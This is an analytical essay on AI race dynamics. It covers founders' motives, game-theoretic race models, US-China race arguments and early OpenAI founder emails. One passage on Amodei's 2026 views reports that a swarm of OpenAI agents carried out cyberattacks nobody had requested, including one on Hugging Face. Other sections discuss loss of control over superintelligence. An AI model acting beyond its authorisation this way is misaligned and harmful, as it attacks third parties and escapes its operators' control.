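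Other readers questioned Ngo's diagnosis. Environmental groups also want to reorganise much of society, and he did not measure whether the AI safety community seeks more power than these groups do. Asking a government to regulate AI does not put a campaigner in charge of anything, although she may gain influence if her allies help write the rules. Some readers also found the complaint strange coming from an employee of OpenAI, which was seeking far more power than any campaign group. Ngo had acknowledged that AI companies seek power too, but he thought most people already knew this. His explanation of what caused the resistance is the weakest part of his argument, because companies that sell AI and people who dislike regulation would probably have opposed safety rules however modestly the campaigners behaved.

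Ngo later became more critical. In a follow-up essay, *What just happened?*, he argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had diverted alignment research, which is meant to make AI do what people intend, towards making AI more capable. People who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, he wrote, "can't be trusted with great power". Judging people by results avoids the problem of motives. A reply, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, suggests that demands for accountability might only have hidden how little power the alignment community had. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo also wrote that people in these circles avoid thinking about how incentives skew their judgement, and admitted that he had made this mistake himself when he accepted a job offer.

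### Telling the motives apart

Most founders probably have mixed motives, partly because the same act can serve several motives. A successful funding round makes a founder safer, richer and better known. Motives can also change, as when someone starts a company out of fear and comes to enjoy running it.

A founder's mix of motives affects how she responds to reassurance. In the earlier example, two founders each valued their own success at 100 and their rival's at 40. Suppose fear accounts for 30 points of one founder's 60-point gap and the wish to win accounts for the rest. Proof that her rival is careful would then raise the value she places on his success to 70, just enough to make holding back her better choice. If fear accounts for only 20 points, the same proof would raise that value to 60, and she would still race against a rival who held back. Outsiders can therefore learn more from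 how a founder responds to changed circumstances than from what she says about her motives.

| What happens | A mainly defensive founder | A mainly acquisitive founder |
|---|---|---|
| Someone offers to share control | Accepts if the arrangement also restrains her rivals | Refuses, or keeps a way to overrule the others |
| She can give up equity | Gives it up if she keeps enough votes to protect her aims | Keeps it if she wants money, but may give it up if she wants power or fame |
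| The rival she feared weakens | Eases off | Carries on, or finds another rival to fear |
| A government proposes rules that would bind her | Supports them if they also bind her rivals, even when she is ahead | Supports them mainly when they hurt rivals more |

Giving up equity is weak evidence of selfless motives, because someone can turn down money and still want power or status. Altman reportedly took no shares when OpenAI reorganised, but he still runs the company. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Keeping that pledge would be good evidence against greed, but large donations can also bring influence and admiration.

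A developer's support for regulation can also be a misleading sign of its motives. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both benefited from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because the laws closed their competitors. A large AI developer may similarly welcome safety tests that a start-up can't afford. Opposition to regulation is ambiguous too, because a frightened founder has good reason to reject rules that would slow her down but not her rivals.

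Sharing control is stronger evidence against ambition as a motive if the founder can't take that control back. Easing off when a feared rival weakens would be stronger evidence still, because an ambitious founder would want to extend the lead. But this test is rarely clear-cut. By the time ChatGPT put OpenAI ahead of Google, for example, OpenAI also had Anthropic to worry about.

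## How competition lowers safety in formal models

The founders' motives may matter less than their position. On a structural view of the AI race, the danger comes from incentives that would affect careful, decent people too. In the earlier example, the two fearful founders both raced, although each would have been better off if both had held back.

Mathematical models can show when this reasoning holds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known one. Several later models extend it or drop some of its assumptions.

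### The basic race

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which reflects its talent and resources and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety, because its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

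A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The two fearful founders, who valued their own success at 100 and each other's at 40, have an enmity of 0.6.

Recklessness helps a team more when µ, the maximum capability, is small. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to the team's score. That is always enough to overtake a stronger team that stays fully safe if capabilities range from 0 to 0.1, but usually not if they range from 0 to 10.

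In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI. All n teams face the same choice, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × es/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. This costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

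s = µ/(en).

Every team gains by cutting safety when it is above this level and by adding precautions when it is below. If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 are both fully safe, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its better chance of winning raises its expected payoff by about ε, while the added risk of disaster lowers it by about ε/2. Both teams therefore keep cutting until s reaches 0.5. Each still has an even chance of winning, but half of all wins end in disaster, so the expected payoff falls to 0.25. Neither team wanted this outcome, but as with the founders, good intentions would prevent it only if those intentions reduced enmity.

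### What the teams know

When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can take precautions because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team skimps on safety to improve its chances. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. The most capable team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which even that team is weak.

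If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the capability gap, Δ, between the top two teams. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives its AI a probability of about s − Δ of working. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the second team, so it does better by overtaking if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore limits its safety to Δ/e so that the second team has no reason to overtake, or takes full precautions if Δ is larger than e.

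With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the three cases work out as follows:

- If no team knows any capability, µ equals en. Both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is 0.
- If each team knows its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number. The stronger team's capability averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The lead is that large in only a quarter of races. Averaging over all possible leads gives a risk of 5/12.

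In this example, the more the teams know, the more dangerous the race becomes. Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, meaning that spreading true information can cause harm.

### Enmity and the number of competitors

The same formulas give the risk of disaster for other values of enmity and other numbers of teams. In this table, µ is still 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
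|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Nobody knows the real value of µ or e, so these percentages are not forecasts. But in later models that vary enmity, more of it either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers a promise to share very large profits, which would make losing less bad.

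Enmity (e) in these models also depends on the size of the prize, so even bitter rivals may have a low e if the winner gets only a slightly better tank. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the winner's advantage as a variable and argues that countries might choose a moratorium out of self-interest.

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity. If enmities differ and everyone knows everyone's capability, their reasoning implies that the leader's safety depends on the second team's enmity, which determines how tempted that team is to overtake. The leader's own enmity has no effect, so a well-meaning leader can't make the race safe by itself. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4. If the second team's enmity is 1, the leader's safety will be only 0.4. If the second team's enmity is 0.4 or less, the leader can take full precautions.

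Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, because the most capable team is then less likely to be weak. With e = 1 and µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the same change raises the risk from 10 to 22 percent, because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability.

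In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the number of firms, using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. In practice, new developers have often brought new money into the industry, which makes this result harder to apply.

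They also found that firms may race even when winning is bad for them. Suppose a firm values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −100 (these numbers are invented). If the risk of disaster is 20 percent, winning is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or 60. If more firms enter and the risk rises to 60 percent, winning is worth −20, and the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a rival's win would be worth −60, because the firm would face the same risk of disaster with no chance of its own success. Tan similarly argues in *The Suicide Region* that a disaster shared by everyone does not affect the decision to race.

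Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which winning becomes bad the critical market size. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the market is below the critical size, because firms spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but more dangerous when the market is above it. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

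UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the paper's authors teach, suggests in its account of the paper that this explains why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in AI. Rules that bind everyone would let each of them spend more on safety without falling behind. That is a more charitable reading than the Baptists and bootleggers story, but the model can't show which is true of a particular developer.

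### Races that take time

Real developers make many choices over several years and earn money along the way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Two teams share a small benefit in each round, and the first to finish also wins a large prize. A team that pays for precautions works at speed 1, while a team that skips them works at a higher speed, v. A team that never takes precautions has a probability p of losing everything it has earned.

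The teams belong to a simulated population of 100 and tend to copy those that have done well, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Some teams are always safe, some are never safe, and others start out safe and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

When the prize can be won soon and is worth far more than the income from each round, two thresholds for p sum up the results. If both teams are unsafe, they finish v times as fast as safe teams would, but each loses its winnings with probability p. So when p is greater than 1 − 1/v, both would do better if both were safe. But a safe team that meets an unsafe one loses the prize, so safe behaviour tends to spread only if p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3v).

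If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. When the risk is between them, teams cut corners even though they would all do better if everyone were safe, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, teams are careful without regulation. Below 33 percent, the extra speed is worth the risk, and rules that slow teams down leave them worse off. If more than two teams compete, the upper threshold rises and regulation helps in more cases, because a single reckless team can beat all the careful ones.

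When the prize is far away, the income from each round matters more and most teams act safely. They can even be too cautious for their own good, and Han and colleagues concluded that encouraging some risk could then increase welfare.

Welfare here means the teams' average payoff. In the basic version, a disaster hurts only the team that caused it. Letting the teams share the damage didn't change the results for short races, but neither version counts harm to people outside the race. The warning about harmful regulation therefore applies much better to ordinary product failures than to a catastrophe that kills bystanders. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adds that strong punishment can improve safety in such races even when it is very inefficient.

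*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better. A state that waits long enough will master the technology completely, but its rival may win first.

This changes which races are most dangerous. In the 2013 model, when all teams know each other's capability, the risk is highest if the top two are level. Stafford and colleagues found that a race with a clear leader can be worse. States that are level can each hope to win with a version of the technology they know how to control. A state that is somewhat behind may have to gamble on its best technology before it knows how to control it, and will do so if enmity is high and the technology gives it a real chance of winning. If it is too far behind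 to have much chance, it waits. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour among human players.

Competitors in a long race can also respond to each other's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high enough risk of disaster prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

### The price of safety

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a team loses one unit of speed for each unit of safety it adds. Some real precautions require a smaller sacrifice. Testing finds faults that would put customers off, and training a chatbot to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell. If a team lost only half a unit of speed for each unit of safety, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. In the two-team example with e = 1, the risk would fall from 33 to 8 percent when each team knows only its own capability,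 and from 42 to 23 percent when both teams know both capabilities.

The 2013 model also leaves out reputation. Customers may abandon a company they catch cutting corners. In Han and colleagues' model, each unsafe team has some chance of being found out and earning nothing that round. This deters a lot of unsafe behaviour in a long race, but if the prize is near, losing a few rounds of income hardly matters. Reputation may therefore protect the public least when developers think they are about to win.

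Progress on safety can make precautions easier to take, or it can make a powerful technology less likely to fail. Stafford and colleagues found that the second kind can increase the overall risk. States may use the technology sooner once it seems less dangerous, just as drivers may go faster with better brakes.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version a state can build has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster per use, both states can settle into holding that version back. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both use it at once. Research that reduced the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make each use safer but the race as a whole more dangerous. Further reductions would then lower the overall risk, because both states would already be using that version.

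Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that safety research is generally harmful. When enmity is high, states may already be using their most powerful technology, in which case making it safer helps. Safety research is most dangerous when fear of an accident holds developers back and the research removes only part of the risk they fear.

### Who causes the disaster and who suffers

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) dropped two other assumptions of the 2013 model: that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and that only the winner can cause one.

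If one state cares less about a disaster than the other, it takes fewer precautions. Its rival then also takes fewer than it would against an equally careful opponent. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less about disasters than democracies do, but the result holds whichever state cares less.

If the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance in a failed test, both states take fewer precautions. Each state's precautions then prevent only part of the danger but lower its chances of winning as much as before. This probably describes AI better than the original assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a developer in second or third place could also release a dangerous system. The 2013 model may therefore understate the danger.

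### Whether information is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising claim is that information makes races more dangerous, but even in their own model this is less general than their abstract suggests. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 50 percent if neither team knows any capabilities, 78 percent if each knows only its own, and 67 percent if each knows both.

Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that whether the claim holds also depends on how much luck affects the race. In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. In their model, a team wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m measures how strongly the lead determines the winner. With m = 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time. With m = 10, it wins 88 percent of the time. Races are usually safer when m is low, because teams gain little by cutting safety if luck will probably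 decide the result.

When developers publish their capabilities, rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, but those who learn they are close cut their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information only when m was above 6, which means that a lead of 0.2 wins at least 77 percent of the time. Even then, secrecy may offer little protection. With the same enmity and range of capabilities but no luck, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent whether capabilities are public or private.

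Secrecy can also make a competitor believe that it is behind. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without showing how many they had. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that real evidence of Soviet strength might have discouraged the Americans from racing, though evidence of the true number would presumably have calmed them too. The researchers picked one historical case for each combination of secrecy and gap between competitors, so these cases illustrate the theory without really testing it.

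Part of the original claim still holds. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is always at least as safe when nobody knows any developer's capability, even their own, as when each developer knows its own. But this finding has little practical use, because frontier developers constantly measure their models and can't forget the results.

Information also helps in long races, because competitors need to know what others are doing before they can agree to hold back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) found that a leader can sometimes avoid a race by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. But if the rewards of winning are high, this works only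 when the gap between the two competitors is neither too large nor too small.

The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when rivals are closely matched, hostile and sure that a small lead will decide the race. It also applies only to information about capabilities. In the 2013 model, each team correctly predicts how careful the others will be, but a real developer may think its rivals are more reckless than they are and needlessly cut its own precautions. Accurate information about its rivals' precautions would then make the race safer.

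## Racing so that the right developer wins, and the case against it

If competition lowers safety, someone who fears AI has to decide whether to join the race. Some people argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, so responsible developers should be in front when it arrives. Others think the race is the main danger, and that a worried developer who joins makes it worse. Both sides apply their arguments to companies and to countries, usually the United States and China.

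### The case for being in front

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that safety researchers need the most capable models, because many of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods only work on large models. It admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off, because safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier.

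That argument supports having access to frontier models, which rivals could in principle give to outside researchers. Anthropic has also argued that it matters who leads. In a passage that kouteiheika, a forum commenter, quotes with some scorn, the company calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that a careful and commercially successful company can make its rivals compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

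Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known national version of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, to give whoever had it complete military dominance. He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might last forever, so he wanted the United States to get there well before China. He thought the United States could also use part of a healthy lead to slow down and get safety right, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

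Amodei has also wanted democracies to stay ahead. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he called on them to use AI to achieve military superiority, and he still supports restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. President Trump told CBS in November, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports his view that winning would itself help address the risks.

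Both versions depend on four premises:

- Nobody can stop the development of powerful AI.
- Whoever leads will shape what happens.
- The leader can spend some of its lead on safety.
- The company or country making the argument deserves more trust than its rivals.

The argument needs all four. A trustworthy leader that can't afford to slow down, for example, is not much safer than any other.

### The case that nobody wins

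Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the national version and argue that these assumptions make racing a mistake. If the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and states understand this and want above all to survive, then China would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. China might hold off if it expected to win the race itself, but then the American lead would be too small to allow time for safety work. China might also hold off if it didn't see the danger, but then it would have no reason to race.

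The same assumptions make it harder to keep control of the AI. The first state to build it can gain a decisive advantage only if AI improves too fast for rivals to keep up, and that speed leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over the rest of the world, so Americans who raced to protect democracy might lose it at home.

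Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table has the last two numbers the wrong way round, which would make holding back the better choice in every case.)

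If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) if it races. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so inspectors would not have to catch every violation. But the threshold is this low because 10 is so much larger than 2. If holding back together were worth only 3, p would have to be above 50 percent.

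The disagreement depends on how dangerous racing is for the founder most likely to win, as the earlier example of two fearful founders can show. Those founders faced a prisoner's dilemma partly because the risk of disaster was only 20 percent when one of them raced alone. If that risk were 35 percent, a founder who raced alone would get 57.2, less than the 63 she would get if both held back. She would still race if her rival did, because that would give her 42 instead of 33.8. The higher risk therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each founder would hold back if she trusted the other to do the same.

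Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. American officials consider China's success as bad as human extinction, so they build. They would hold back if inspections cut the 20 percent to below 10. Their decision also depends heavily on enmity, meaning how bad they consider Chinese dominance. If they considered it only a third as bad as extinction, and China were equally likely to lose control, the expected loss would be 8 percent of the worst case from holding back and 10 percent from building, so they would hold back.

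In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre doubts that winning the race would give the winner power, because he thinks no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence. He argues that everyone in the race assumes intelligence is power and mistakenly expects to be its best holder. Companies see themselves as responsible stewards, and countries as guardians against hostile powers.

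People who want to stay in front can reply that nobody knows this yet. In 2023, Anthropic thought that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If it proved impossible, the company said, nobody should build such systems, and Anthropic's role would be to collect the evidence and warn others. So Anthropic and Aguirre disagree partly about a technical question. However, Anthropic also said that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems existed, so the warning could come too late.

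### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talking about an AI race is dangerous even if no one is racing. Officials who think of AI as a contest see caution as falling behind and have less patience for debate about what the technology is for. Foreign officials hear the same talk and conclude that they should race too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested presenting AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

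According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2026 and concluded that people associated with the United States had created almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the American government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is strange if it believes it is in such a race. They fear that China will start racing if it becomes convinced that the United States already is.

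Some Chinese reactions fit this fear. The state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan for slowing down as an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Xi Jinping has said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Both statements suggest that China's leaders notice when Americans talk about staying ahead, though neither shows that China is racing.

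Defenders of the American position can answer that public statements reveal little about secret plans. Chinese companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to build better models, and could come close to superintelligence without their government deciding to race. The criticism of race talk is therefore stronger against claims about China's intentions than against claims about what it may soon be able to do.

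Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country could lead in some AI capabilities and not others, and by a little or a lot. It isn't clear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant.

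### Whether one more careful developer helps

AI would arrive even if any one company stopped building it. But if all the frontier developers stopped together, it would probably arrive much later, so the claim that nobody can stop AI is weaker for the group than for a single company. In January 2026 Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", arguing that the recipe for building it is simple and that authoritarian countries would carry on because nobody could force them to comply.

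A careful newcomer also adds competition, which can make the other developers less careful. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 percent when only the existing developers are racing. The newcomer's arrival makes them hurry, so the risk if one of them wins rises to 24 percent. The risk if the newcomer wins is half that, 12 percent. If the newcomer has a one in three chance of winning, the overall risk is ⅓ × 12 + ⅔ × 24, which is still 20 percent. With these invented numbers, the newcomer reduces the overall risk only if its chance of winning is greater than one in three.

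If the newcomer's safety research and example brought its rivals' risk back down to 20 percent, its arrival would help no matter how rarely it won. Amodei hopes a race to the top will have this effect. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 essay, objects that the essay never explains why other developers would pay attention to the company's safety work. He also says it doesn't discuss incentives, although the company, its funders and its employees would all face strong pressure to speed up.

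However, a careful developer that steps aside may achieve little. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia recounts how the Trump administration publicly cut ties with Anthropic in February 2026 after the company objected to the Pentagon using AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Within hours OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon, saying it had negotiated safeguards independently, and Google followed. Anthropic lost a customer and may have strengthened its reputation, but the Pentagon still got AI from its competitors.

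The example partly supports both sides. Someone less strict did take Anthropic's place. Yet Anthropic was already a leading developer, and it still could not set the terms for anyone else. A leader's refusal has more effect when its rivals can't offer a good substitute.

### Whether anyone would spend a lead on safety

A developer with a lead can slow down, but it also has reasons not to. Anthropic showed restraint early on, when it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude four months later. By Anthropic's own account, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed by then.

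A more recent decision went the other way. According to Murgia, Anthropic in 2026 weakened its promise to halt work on its models, or withhold them, if it could not guarantee proper safety measures in advance. It cited pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in pledges that only one company makes. The company's reasons may have been sound, but a developer can use a lead to slow down for safety only if it is willing to let rivals catch up. In September, Karpf (2026) described Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as currently winning the race.

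Aschenbrenner's plan also works only if the American government wants to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They also question his assumption that the United States could build superintelligence without provoking a war, and could then either persuade China to accept its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

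A country's lead is also different from a company's. If American developers are a year ahead of China but within a month of each other, the leader can slow down alone for at most a month before another overtakes it. Together, they could slow down for most of the year, if the law allowed them to agree on it. In January Amodei proposed creating this kind of lead over China by denying it chips, so that democracies could build more carefully and still get there first. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei later acknowledged that the size of the lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down.

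Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that a developer who is behind has no lead to use for safety. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a larger known lead can likewise take more precautions without falling behind. But the teams in that model choose their precautions only once. A real developer that is a year ahead can also use the year to extend its lead, and the people who most feared a rival may be the slowest to decide that their lead is large enough.

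### Everyone's claim to be the responsible one

Murgia writes that each company thinks it should be trusted with powerful AI because its rival is flawed. A former Anthropic researcher told her that one reason the companies keep racing is "being caught up in your own narrative that you're the good guys". If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, so an outsider learns almost nothing when every developer makes this claim.

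This doesn't make all developers equally careful, and one of the five could still be right. Outsiders can compare what companies publish, which contracts they refuse and whether they keep promises that cost them money. Anthropic's decision to give up the Pentagon's business was better evidence of its principles than any essay, but weakening its promise to halt was evidence against them. Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Even the most careful developer might be less careful than the public would choose to be.

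### What each side now concedes

In September 2026, Amodei began to argue that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the safety of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

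Anthropic had already moved in this direction in June, when it said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the statement. The company and Amodei still want careful people to lead frontier development, and Amodei still wants democracies to keep their lead over China.

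Trump has conceded less. In September he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", but by November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't put the United States behind China, according to Financial Express. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told other leaders that "we have to be careful" with AI but rejected any "globalist regulation" of it, as Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports.

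Opponents of racing have made concessions too. Katzke and Futerman thought an agreement on superintelligence was realistic partly because building it would require enormous data centres that other countries could see. They accepted that arms control for AI in general was unlikely to succeed, and that better algorithms could make even their narrower agreement harder to enforce. Rendall and colleagues doubted that states would accept the monitoring an international ban would need, and expected that people would eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

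Rendall and colleagues therefore put more hope in safety research, which a country can do alone and share with its rivals. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet missile launched by mistake. Sharing methods for controlling AI would similarly protect everyone if a rival won the race. But researchers may need access to the most capable models to develop those methods, which was Anthropic's original reason for building such models.

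## What founders wrote and said about their rivals

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many private messages in which the company's founders discussed their rivals and one another. Most date from 2015 to 2018, long before the lawsuit, so they are better evidence of what the founders wanted than what they have since told a court. *OpenAI email archives* collects the court exhibits and the emails OpenAI published on its website, arranged chronologically.

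Musk and OpenAI each chose what to publish, however, and a short quotation can mislead. In one filing, Musk's lawyers described him as insisting on a 2017 call that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. According to the fuller notes of the call in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk was asking how to turn the nonprofit into something both essentially philanthropic and a for-profit corporation. OpenAI is selective too, and its copy of the most important email differs from the court exhibit by a few words.

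### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn as much as they might at a successful start-up.

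This exchange already contains two premises of the case for leading AI development, that nobody can stop AI and that it matters who leads. Neither man argued for them in that summer's emails. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

In June, Altman proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology for the good of the world, and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk agreed to everything. But when they drafted OpenAI's launch announcement in December, Altman wrote that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". His offer to share control passes one of the tests for a defensive motive, but he chose the other four men himself, and all of them were very rich.

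They feared Google mostly because of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, and Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought it probably had a better than 10 percent chance of succeeding within two or three years. He also wrote that overestimating competitors is far better than underestimating them. Mearsheimer gives states similar advice. A founder who follows it will rarely feel safe, because she treats any uncertainty about a rival's strength as a reason to do more.

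Musk gave no evidence in these emails for his view of Hassabis. A reader commenting on the archive found Musk's fear strange, since Hassabis seems to hold ordinary humanist values. But Sutskever and Brockman also wrote in 2017 that they feared what Hassabis might do. Musk has explained his fear of Google better. He says Larry Page once called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life forms, though he gave this account later, and journalists disagree about whether the quarrel took place in 2013 or afterwards.

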